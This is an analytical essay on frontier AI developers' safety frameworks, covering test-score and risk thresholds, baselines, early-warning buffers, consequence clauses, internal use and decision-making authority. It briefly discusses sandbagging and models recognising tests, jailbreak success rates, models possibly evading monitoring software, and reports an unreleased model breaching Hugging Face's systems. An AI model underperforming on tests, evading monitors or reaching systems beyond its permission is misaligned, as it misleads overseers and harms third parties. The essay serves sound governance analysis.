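The most definite kind of threshold is a limit on a test score. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes an earlier framework under which xAI, which makes the Grok models, would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI has since revised its framework (xAI 2025, dated 30 December; xAI 2026, in effect from 30 June), so these may not be its current limits.

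A model can meet a score threshold without being safe. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI did not specify whether the 1-in-20 limit applied with or without jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a model's refusals. xAI used the MASK limit to assess the risk that people could lose control of a model. A model that lies under pressure 49 percent of the time would pass, and it isn't obvious how that percentage relates to the risk.

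A rate per request can also understate the risk, because an attacker can ask again. Suppose a model answers each restricted request with a probability of 5 percent, and the attempts are independent. The chance that someone who tries 20 times gets at least one answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a question once may well refuse every rewording, and a company that monitors use may notice the attacker before the twentieth try. Still, a reader can conclude little from a limit of 5 percent without knowing how many attempts an attacker gets.

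Meta gives more detail about its scores. As an illustration, it would accept a model that responds safely to at least 80 percent of requests on BioTIER, a test of refusals on biological weapons, and to at least 40 percent when testers use a typical set of attacks. Three in five attacks would succeed against a model that only just met the 40 percent figure. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in three tries about 94 percent of the time. Meta adds that it may raise the figures for more capable models and that it also requires evidence of reliable refusal.

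In its cyber test, Meta rates a model no higher than moderate if, in every category of simple hacking exercises, the model solves fewer than 75 percent when given ten tries at each. This is more cautious than it looks, because repeated tries raise the model's score, just as they would improve its chances in a real attack. A model that solved each exercise on only 13 percent of single attempts would reach the 75 percent mark, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75.

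Even a good test has sampling error. Suppose testers give a model 200 restricted queries and it answers 8. The measured rate is 4 percent, under a 5 percent limit. But the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result, runs from about 2 to 8 percent, so the model may already be over the limit. A model with a true rate of 6 percent would answer 8 or fewer of the 200 queries in roughly one test out of seven.

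The company could reduce this uncertainty by running more queries, but at the same measured rate it would need nearly 1,900 before the whole interval fell below 5 percent. With only 200 queries, the model could answer no more than three for the interval to stay below that limit. A limit on a test score should therefore specify whether it applies to the measured rate or to the top of the interval, because a company that uses the measured rate will sometimes pass models whose true rate is over the limit. The calculation also treats the 200 queries as a random sample of what attackers would ask. Test writers may miss some of what attackers would try, and adding more queries of the same kind would not correct for that.

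### Risk thresholds

For a single kind of attack, a risk threshold limits this quantity:

> Extra expected harm per year = (yearly probability with the model − yearly probability without it) × harm from one attack

Here is an example with invented numbers. An attack with a known pathogen would kill 10,000 people. In 2023, before the model existed, the probability of such an attack was 1 in 1,000 per year, which gives 10 expected deaths a year. If the company releases its model without safeguards, the probability rises to 5 in 1,000 and the expected deaths rise to 50, an increase of 40. Safeguards that prevent 90% of that increase reduce it to 4. If the company's limit is 5 extra expected deaths per year, it can release the model with the safeguards but not without them.

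An expected 40 deaths a year represents a 1-in-250 chance each year of an additional attack that kills 10,000, so a typical year would have no such attack. Many people would regard that risk as worse than 40 separate deaths, and a company that agreed could set a lower maximum probability for larger disasters.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung made the main theoretical case for risk thresholds in 2024. They argued that a risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it specifies how much risk is too much. A company that sets a capability threshold also makes a judgement about acceptable risk, but that judgement is implicit. They conceded that risk is harder to estimate reliably than capability, so they recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. In their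 Berkeley work on intolerable risk, Raman and colleagues advised aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data are scarce.

The reply is that nobody can yet supply the probabilities, partly because AI has few past accidents to learn from, as some experts pointed out at the Paris session. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the existing numbers often come from consulting experts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, also acknowledges how hard it is to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, and attributes the difficulty to the complexity that emerges at each new level of ability.

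In the invented example, if experts think the estimate of 4 extra deaths with safeguards could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.4 to 40. That is not a wide range for an event with almost no precedents. The limit of 5 falls inside it, so the company cannot tell whether the release is acceptable, and a manager who wanted a particular answer could find an expert to support it.

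This objection is a good reason not to make a risk estimate the only trigger. It is a weaker reason to do without risk estimates, because a company that cannot say even roughly how much harm a capability would add has no basis for setting a threshold at that capability either. Koessler and colleagues' recommendation still holds, because it uses the uncertain risk estimate to set the threshold and something easier to test to decide whether a model has crossed it.

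### Fixed baselines and marginal risk

The result also depends on what the company compares its model with. The calculation above used the world of 2023. If a competitor has released a similar model without safeguards, and expected deaths have already risen from 10 to 48 per year, the company's own unprotected model would bring the total to 50, adding only 2 deaths per year to the current level.

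| Release | Extra expected deaths per year, compared with 2023 | Extra expected deaths per year, compared with the world after the competitor's release |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 40 | 2 |
| With safeguards | 4 | 0.2 |

With a limit of 5, the same model requires safeguards under the fixed baseline but not under the marginal comparison. The marginal result depends on the order of release, because the first company's model counts as adding nearly all the danger and the second company's model then counts as almost harmless.

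Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If ten successive releases each add 4 expected deaths, and each company compares its model with the world just before release, all ten stay under the limit. Together they add 40, which would have been enough to prevent a company from releasing a single model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It also sees problems with a fixed baseline. A careful developer could fall behind if others accept more risk, and the danger from attackers changes over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

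According to the forum, companies disagreed in mid-2025 about what to compare a model with. Anthropic compared a model before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline. Microsoft used currently available tools, including open-weight models, as its baseline, and Amazon used other public research and existing tools.

A company may also use both methods at different stages, so the threshold can stay fixed while the standard for deploying a model that reaches it changes. OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, but when its safety advisers later judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the baseline risk from other developers' models. Google similarly reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards.

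Meta seems to have made its comparison stricter. The forum reported that Meta counted an outcome as "net new" only if people could not achieve it with existing tools, including other frontier models. In its current framework, Meta asks whether people could achieve the outcome with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Under that wording, an outcome can count as new even if a competitor's model already makes it possible.

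Both comparisons are hard to make. To use a 2021 baseline properly, a company has to find out what a novice could do without modern AI. That was easy in 2021, but people recruited for tests now have years of experience with chatbots, and ordinary search engines give AI-written answers. For a marginal comparison, a company has to test its competitors' models and safeguards, usually with much less access than it has to its own, and predict how long those models will stay available.

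A marginal comparison estimates how much one release will change the risk, while a fixed baseline shows how far the overall risk has risen. A company that uses only marginal comparisons could judge every release correctly and still not know how much risk the industry has added.

### Why tests can understate what a model can do

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Meta also gives its models a generous text limit and checks the test records for failures that a user could easily fix. If Meta might release the weights, it trains the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable others could make it.

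Even so, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users will find techniques that the testers didn't know about or that nobody had invented yet. Google similarly warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out an ability than its own testers did. It makes an exception for AI research. Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up that work with its models, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence.

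A model may also perform significantly differently in a safety test than under real conditions, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. Meta lists the ability to recognise a test among the dangers it looks for. It also keeps some tests away from the teams that train its models, so that the models don't learn those tests. As a fallback, OpenAI assumes a conservative upper bound on what the model could have done without sandbagging. It is right to err on the high side, but the bound is partly guesswork because testers have seen only what the model did.

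Tests can also overstate danger. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to its release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. A model might answer those questions well and still be unable to teach a beginner to handle living cultures. OpenAI can check for this with "deep dives", which include laboratory studies and expert attempts to misuse the model. These take longer and cost more than automated tests, which is a problem for a company that releases models often.

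Because test scores can overstate or understate a model's capability, OpenAI does not rely on them alone. It sets "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical capability, and then makes a judgement based on all the evidence. This protects against a bad test, but it also makes the threshold less definite than a published score would be, because someone inside the company can decide that a high score doesn't show the model has reached the threshold.

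### Why companies say they "cannot rule out" a level

Failure on an easy test is the easiest result to interpret. If a model cannot break into a simple, isolated machine even with good tools, it almost certainly cannot break into a well-defended company network. Meta designs its first round of tests on this principle, to confirm the absence of risk. But once a model passes the easy tests, they no longer provide evidence that the risk is absent, and they don't prove that the model can do the harder task.

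Models' scores on the easy tests have risen quickly. On one set of hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said it would plan and test as though each new model could reach the High threshold.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical at that point. It called the finding preliminary and continued testing, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI was following the approach it had taken to biology in 2025, but at a higher capability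 level.

The definition of Critical includes a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity, in many well-defended systems, without human help. To show that a model cannot do this, testers would have to try it on a wide range of real systems and be confident that a better set-up wouldn't change the result. This difficulty helps explain the phrase "cannot rule out", which means the company treats the model as dangerous until it has evidence otherwise. That is the safer default for a release rule, because delaying a safe product does less harm than releasing a model that the public could use as a weapon.

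The phrase covers a 5 percent chance and a 95 percent chance equally well, so readers cannot tell which the company means. If a developer eventually has to use it for every new model, the threshold will no longer distinguish between models, and the decision to deploy will depend entirely on the safeguards.

### Early-warning margins

Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level to give warning if a model might reach that level before the next risk assessment. The gap between the two is called the safety buffer. If progress is so fast that the buffer has become too small, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

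In outline, the calculation is:

> Alert score = danger score − expected gain before the next test − allowance for measurement error

OpenAI's hacking scores show how large the buffer may have to be. They rose 49 points in about three months, from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Suppose a company believes that danger begins at 90 percent on those exercises, tests every three months, and allows 5 points for error. Its alert should then be at 90 − 49 − 5, or 36 percent. GPT-5 would not have set off that alert, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have, while still below the danger score. An alert at 80 percent would have given no warning in November, and the next model might have scored above 90.

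This is only a rough illustration, because the two models are of different types and scores cannot keep rising by 49 points on a scale that ends at 100. It also leaves out the time it takes to build safeguards. If that takes six months and scores rise at the pace of late 2025, the company would have to start building them before any alert on this test. OpenAI allows for this by starting on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

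A low alert score also means more false alarms, so a company needs a sensible way to handle them. Meta provisionally rates a model High if it reaches 75 percent on the simple hacking exercises. The rating applies until Meta has finished harder, more realistic tests, and Meta won't go ahead with the planned deployment in the meantime. Slow testing therefore delays the release, which gives Meta a reason to finish the tests.

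### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed a much more general trigger. In it, OpenAI's leaders called for shared capability thresholds across the industry and favoured perplexity as the basis, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower number is better (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model is then about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

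Perplexity is attractive as a threshold measure because it is a single number that tracks general ability, so a company cannot easily dispute what counts as crossing the threshold. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the values are hard to compare across laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI published its own perplexity figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

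Perplexity is also only loosely related to any particular harm. Removing dangerous biology from a model's training data might make the model much less useful to a weapon-maker while barely changing its perplexity on ordinary text. OpenAI proposes that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on whether developers can still monitor what the model is doing. Perplexity is then a signal to check a model's safeguards, and the other tests are used to judge specific dangers.

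## What company frameworks require when safeguards fall short

A framework's consequence clause states what the company will do when a model crosses a threshold and its safeguards are not good enough. Amazon promises not to deploy such a model. Microsoft promises to pause, and OpenAI promises to wait until it judges the risk low enough. Anthropic, which published the first framework with such a clause, no longer has an unconditional one.

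Four of the twelve companies have changed or added to their frameworks since METR compared them in December 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Meta has replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and xAI has revised its framework twice. OpenAI has kept its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

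The table is ordered roughly from the strictest wording to the loosest. For the other eight companies and xAI, it describes the framework versions that METR compared, and the last two columns follow METR's classification.

| Company and version | What it promises if safeguards fall short | Holds back release? | Halts development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | It "will not deploy" a model past a critical threshold without appropriate safeguards | Yes | No |
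| Microsoft | It will pause until adequate safeguards exist | Yes | Yes |
| Google, version 3.0 | It will deploy only after finding the safety case adequate | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, version 2 | It will deploy "only if" validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Yes | At Critical |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | It will wait until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Yes | At Critical |
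| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A model above acceptable risk is "not deployed unless" further safeguards suffice | Yes | By implication |
| G42 | It will stop if a dangerous ability arrives before the safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | It will hold back release in the same situation | Yes | No |
| xAI, before its latest revisions | It will hold back release in the same situation | Yes | No |
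| Magic and NVIDIA | They will halt development in the same situation | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | It will publish risk reports and a safety roadmap; some commitments depend on competitors | No fixed rule | No fixed rule |
| Cohere | No stated stop | No | No |

### How much the wording matters

Amazon's framework has the plainest do-not-deploy clause, but it applies only while "appropriate" safeguards are missing, and Amazon decides which safeguards are appropriate. This vague exception may make the clause less binding than a more mildly worded one with a precise exception.

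In its 2025 framework, Meta's instruction for a model rated High was "Do not release", and the company promised to "stop development" of a Critical model whose risk it could not mitigate. The corresponding headings in the current version are "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". Meta kept the sentence about a Critical model that it cannot make safe, but removed the words "stop development and".

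Meta's new text changes the deployment rule mostly in tone. Meta may release a High or Critical model only if it has defined, built and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The new text also defines a moderate-risk model as one that could not substantially contribute to any of Meta's catastrophe scenarios.

Meta's rule on development has become less clear. Its table of thresholds says the company may continue developing a Critical model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase the table does not define. The text below the table requires the risk to be reduced to moderate or lower. The framework could therefore be cited to justify either continuing or stopping development.

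Microsoft's promise to pause sounds milder than a refusal, but it covers development as well as deployment and has no time limit.

Google's clause puts the burden of proof on those who want to release a model, because Google must first find the safety case adequate. This matters most when the evidence is thin. If testers run out of time before anyone knows whether the safeguards work, a rule against releasing a model with inadequate safeguards might not apply, since nobody has found them inadequate, but Google's clause would still block the release. The weakness is again the standard, because a company that wants to release a model may accept a thin argument as adequate.

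OpenAI also requires a positive finding that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards meet this standard. Otherwise it can ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones or different deployment conditions. The panel also tries to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Although that is a reasonable aim for a product company, it is an odd instruction for a panel that may need to stop a launch.

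The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is mostly fair, though OpenAI does promise to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and a score that it must reach. But it makes those choices for each deployment, and it describes its published examples as illustrations rather than a checklist, so an outsider cannot tell beforehand which result would stop a release.

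OpenAI's 2023 rule left less to judgement at this last step because it allowed deployment only if a model scored medium or below. People still had to assign the scores, but the scores then determined whether the model could be deployed. OpenAI has since dropped the low and medium levels, which it says played no part in how it ran the framework.

Magic and NVIDIA each have a rule for halting development but, unusually, none for halting deployment. Read literally, such a rule would let a company stop training a dangerous model and then sell the version it already had. Presumably neither company intends this, but it is a good reason for the Seoul commitments to cover both development and deployment.

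Cohere's framework does not require the company to halt when safeguards fall short. It also covers different harms from other companies' frameworks. METR lists these as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. A company can reduce most of them with filters and fixes after release, so Cohere may have seen less need for a requirement to halt. That reasoning would no longer hold if a Cohere model became useful for making biological weapons.

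### One model under five frameworks

Suppose a company has trained a model that gives people with a basic technical background real help in making a known biological weapon. The company adds refusal training and a filter. Specialists spend two weeks trying to bypass these safeguards, and 70 percent of their attempts succeed. The company had planned to release the model on its website next month.

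Under Amazon's framework, the model would be past a critical threshold for weapons, and safeguards that fail 70 percent of the time are not appropriate on any ordinary reading. Amazon therefore could not deploy the model, but it could continue training it because the framework has no condition for halting development.

Microsoft would first have to rate the model. Under the definitions that METR quotes, a model is High if it meaningfully helps someone with, for example, a science degree to develop and deliver a known weapon, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a person of low skill. The hypothetical model could get either rating, but in both cases Microsoft would have to pause deployment and development because it cannot yet mitigate the risk. The pause can't sensibly include work on the safeguards, because Microsoft needs that work to end the pause.

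To reach Google's first threshold for such weapons, a model must do more than help a novice. The help must reach people with low to medium resources and produce additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. If Google's analysts concluded that the model gives real help but that few novices could obtain the materials, the model would not have reached the threshold and the clause would not apply. If the model has reached the threshold, Google cannot deploy it without finding the safety case adequate, and a 70 percent failure rate would make that finding very hard to defend.

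The invented model closely matches OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology. OpenAI's staff would write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, covering how the harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group could not honestly say it was confident in these safeguards, so the rule would block next month's release. Development could continue under tighter security, because only a Critical rating would halt it.

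OpenAI would reach the same answer under its second document, because both documents use identical wording for the middle tier of biological risk. They set very different thresholds for severe harm. The governance framework counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count only under the governance framework, but this difference matters little for the invented model because of the shared wording.

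Anthropic's requirements have changed the most. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under that version, Anthropic could not have released the hypothetical model with failed safeguards, because the model would have met the policy's threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds.

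GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, as a substantial update. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi interpreted the new text as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

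Anthropic could well hold the model back in this example. The same commentary notes that the protections of the third safety level, which Anthropic designed for models like this one, should continue to apply, and that senior officers and the board can veto large advances in capability. But they are not required to use that veto to stop a release, whereas version 2.2 required the company to wait.

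### Narrower and wider than the Seoul condition

Most company clauses apply earlier than the last sentence of paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, which arguably does not apply while a company can still expect to fix its safeguards. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Meta would all have to hold back the hypothetical model now, even if they expected to repair its filter later. Their clauses here resemble paragraph IV's more ordinary requirement that residual risk stay below the threshold.

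The frameworks' conditions for stopping development are often narrower than those for refusing release. Amazon and Naver have no condition for stopping development, and neither did xAI in the version METR read. OpenAI and Meta stop development only at a higher risk rating than the one at which they refuse release, as paragraph II of the Seoul commitments allows.

Some clauses also cover fewer harms. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its main categories and into a research category, partly because it cannot study weapon design fully without classified information. If a model shows a worrying ability in either area, OpenAI promises to heighten safeguards and consult the government, but not to hold the model back.

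The Frontier Governance Framework restores part of this coverage by including nuclear and radiological risks and harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections. But OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than tests before release. The company would therefore have little evidence on which to refuse deployment over manipulation, so the clause would rarely stop a model for that reason, even though it covers the harm.

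Anthropic's framework makes its requirements depend on what competitors do. This is the clearest departure from the Seoul commitments, because paragraph IV makes no exception for a company whose rival has already released a similar model.

### Ways out short of refusal

A company with the invented model can do several things besides shelving it, and most frameworks encourage at least one of them.

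A company whose safeguards fall short can test them again. OpenAI's panel may ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, and Meta's decision-makers may ask for more testing or information. Retesting is sensible if the original test was poor, but it also gives inadequate safeguards more chances to pass. If inadequate safeguards have a 20 percent chance of passing any one test by luck, and the tests are independent, the chance that they pass at least one of three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. A company can avoid this problem by counting every result, including the failures. Meta promises to publish the results that justify its rating of the remaining risk, though it may redact some details.

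Restricted access is a more substantial alternative. OpenAI still counts it as a safeguard, now under the name "trust-based access". OpenAI could give the hypothetical model to a few vaccine laboratories whose staff it had checked, without repairing the filter. If the checks are good, this lowers the risk, but the company then has to consider new failures, such as a stolen password or a dishonest employee at one of the laboratories.

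Meta has a similar option for cyber capabilities. When a model reaches Meta's threshold for skills that help both attackers and defenders, the company considers giving defenders, such as large software providers, access that others don't get. The defenders could then find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

Limiting the number of users is different from choosing them. Meta uses "controlled deployments", in which a small percentage of a product's users get a model before everyone else. Imagine a service with 100 million users, 1,000 of whom would try to misuse a dangerous model. A trial with 1 percent of users, chosen at random, would reach a million people, including about ten of those 1,000, which may be too many if the model could help make a pathogen. However, Meta requires a preliminary assessment before trials of models likely to be more capable than earlier ones.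 If the assessment shows materially higher risk, Meta has to add sufficient safeguards before going ahead.

A company can also narrow the product. For a model behind an API, Meta tests against attackers who send clever prompts. If customers can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), Meta must also consider attackers who train away the refusals. Dropping fine-tuning removes that kind of attack. This would not be enough for the invented model, which fails against prompts alone. It also blocks only 30 percent of attacks, below the 40 percent that Meta gives as an example of an acceptable score.

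Interim measures let some work continue until permanent safeguards are finished. OpenAI used them in its research systems in 2026. After one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then restored "a more limited and secure path" for running code and assessed each type of task before allowing it to resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Any interim measure risks becoming permanent, because once work has restarted, nobody is waiting for the better safeguard.

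Finally, the company can release a weaker model in place of the dangerous one. A do-not-deploy condition applies to a particular model, so releasing a substitute complies if the substitute is below the threshold. Developers often make a smaller model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one, and some of the dangerous ability may carry over. OpenAI ordinarily exempts a distilled model from extra safety measures only if the original was below High, so a distilled version of the invented model would not qualify. Meta similarly presumes that a model with minor modifications has the same risk rating as the original.

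These options mostly concern unreleased models. The texts are weaker on safeguards that fail after release. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. Meta promises to keep monitoring. In the governance framework, OpenAI also promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, which is useful because staff can later compare events with the list. None of these promises commits either company to withdrawing the model.

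### Internal use

OpenAI's employees could use the hypothetical model, but the public could not. For a model with High capability in biology, OpenAI requires tight security during development but requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. This treats staff as trusted users, which is reasonable when the risk is that the model gives advice on weapons, because a few thousand identifiable employees pose less danger than the general public.

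The argument is weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. OpenAI therefore has a stricter rule for models rated High in cyber capability, requiring safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use. A model that can break into hardened systems might also get past the software OpenAI uses to monitor it. A model rated High in biology needs a report on such safeguards only if it can also carry out long tasks without human direction.

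The governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI has since described a broader practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The review before internal deployment applies whatever the type of risk. OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. However, the post describes current practice, which OpenAI could change more easily than a published framework.

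Meta mostly handles internal use through reporting, which doesn't stop anything by itself. It regularly assesses the catastrophic risk from its staff's use of frontier models and gives a summary to the relevant authorities "as appropriate". Internal use can also affect a model's rating. Meta rates a model Critical in biology if the model could meaningfully contribute to a weapons scenario before full deployment, including through staff use or theft of the weights, and that rating restricts further development.

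Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review process before internal deployment. It also argues that, for several forms of misalignment, catastrophic harm is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. If Anthropic is right, a rule that applies only to public release misses most of that danger. A biological weapons threshold instead addresses harm that comes from giving outsiders access, so a single release clause can't cover both risks well.

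### Training

The table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical capability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would allow OpenAI to resume development once it had specified those measures, even if it had not implemented them. A separate passage largely rules this out by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

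In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities but had not concluded that it did, so it was unclear whether the halt clause applied. OpenAI had said in its governance framework, published in May, that it had sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule out that the model was. If it applied that practice to the clause, it would have had to halt Astra's development until it had a Critical standard.

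OpenAI slowed development without stopping all of it. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. Help Net Security reported that some Astra training and testing met the new security standards, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused until OpenAI moved them to safer systems.

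This was a partial halt, and perhaps better than the blanket halt the framework describes. It focused on the work that lacked protection, and a company needs to run a dangerous model to learn how to control it. But it is hard to reconcile with the framework's words "halt further development", and readers would not have predicted it. When OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework, it could improve it by replacing the blanket halt with a list of the work that must stop and the work that may continue.

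OpenAI has already introduced a more precise rule. If its monitoring raises an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to decide whether it is a false alarm. If they cannot tell, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In effect, this is a consequence clause for a single training run. The rule covers reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier Sol model, and OpenAI has extended it to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

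### Open weights

OpenAI treats releasing a model's weights as a significant change to how the model is deployed, so a model that was safe enough behind an API does not automatically qualify for download. If the existing reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards no longer apply, OpenAI has to test it again, and it expects to include fine-tuning in the tests.

Meta has more reason to be specific, since it plans to keep publishing some model weights. It updates its public report when a model moves from closed to open release, and tests the safeguards against attackers who can train the model further. It does not prohibit open release of a model rated High, but asks for the same reduction in risk to moderate or lower.

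For the invented model, that requirement should rule out releasing the weights. Suppose the company repairs the filter so that 90 percent of attacks fail. This might be enough if the model stays behind an API, but an attacker who downloads the weights can get around both the filter and the model's refusals. To release the weights under Meta's rule, the company would first have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model itself, so that further training could not easily restore it.

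## Who is told and who decides

A consequence clause takes effect only when someone concludes that a model has crossed a threshold or that its safeguards are not good enough. METR lists accountability among the frameworks' common elements, and the Seoul signatories agreed to assign roles for keeping their commitments but did not agree on who should fill them. Most companies have given the final decision to their own senior executives, with varying amounts of advice from below and oversight from above.

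### A test result at OpenAI

At OpenAI, staff would first run automated tests on the invented biology model from the last section and compile the results into a Capabilities Report, noting anything that should affect how readers interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation. It can also choose to consult outside experts.

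The panel would presumably find that this model has a High capability, then use the Safeguards Report to judge the remaining risk. It sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. They may also decide without the panel's participation, so the panel cannot delay a launch by failing to reach a view.

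The panel has more authority earlier in the process. It approves the accounts of how each kind of harm could happen, and it makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when staff are unsure. But its members are not very independent. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the members and their chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the panel needs. OpenAI wants the terms to bring in fresh perspectives, and they may, but they also make it easy to replace a member who keeps recommending against launches.

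The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive. It has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the chief executive does not have to notify the committee before a release or after rejecting the panel's advice. If the committee learns of a launch a week later, the board can still have the model taken off OpenAI's servers, but it could not recall the weights if OpenAI had published them.

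Employees might find out sooner if OpenAI's chief executive launched a model against the panel's advice. OpenAI keeps a record of the panel's decisions and reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the panel's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Staff could then compare the recommendation with what was launched, which is a weak check but makes it harder to override the panel quietly.

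As with releases, the panel recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and the chief executive decides. OpenAI has a separate framework that explains its legal compliance. It presents material updates to that framework to the board committee and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland, which provides its most capable models in the European Union. Those directors oversee the risks for EU purposes and receive the updates "for oversight", which is less than a right to approve them.

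### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, staff sent a report on a model's capabilities to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided together whether the model had stayed below the threshold and whether to deploy it. The officer was a staff member responsible for making sure the company designed the policy well and carried it out. The officer's duties included approving deployment decisions, so a refusal ought to have blocked a release. It is less clear what would have happened if the two had disagreed.

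If Anthropic's decision-makers chose to deploy a model, they first had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. They had no vote on a release, and Anthropic had to consult them about changes to the policy but did not need their approval. The trust's influence comes mainly from the directors it chooses. Telling the board and the trust before the launch gave them a chance to object when an objection could still affect the decision, which OpenAI's rules do not guarantee.

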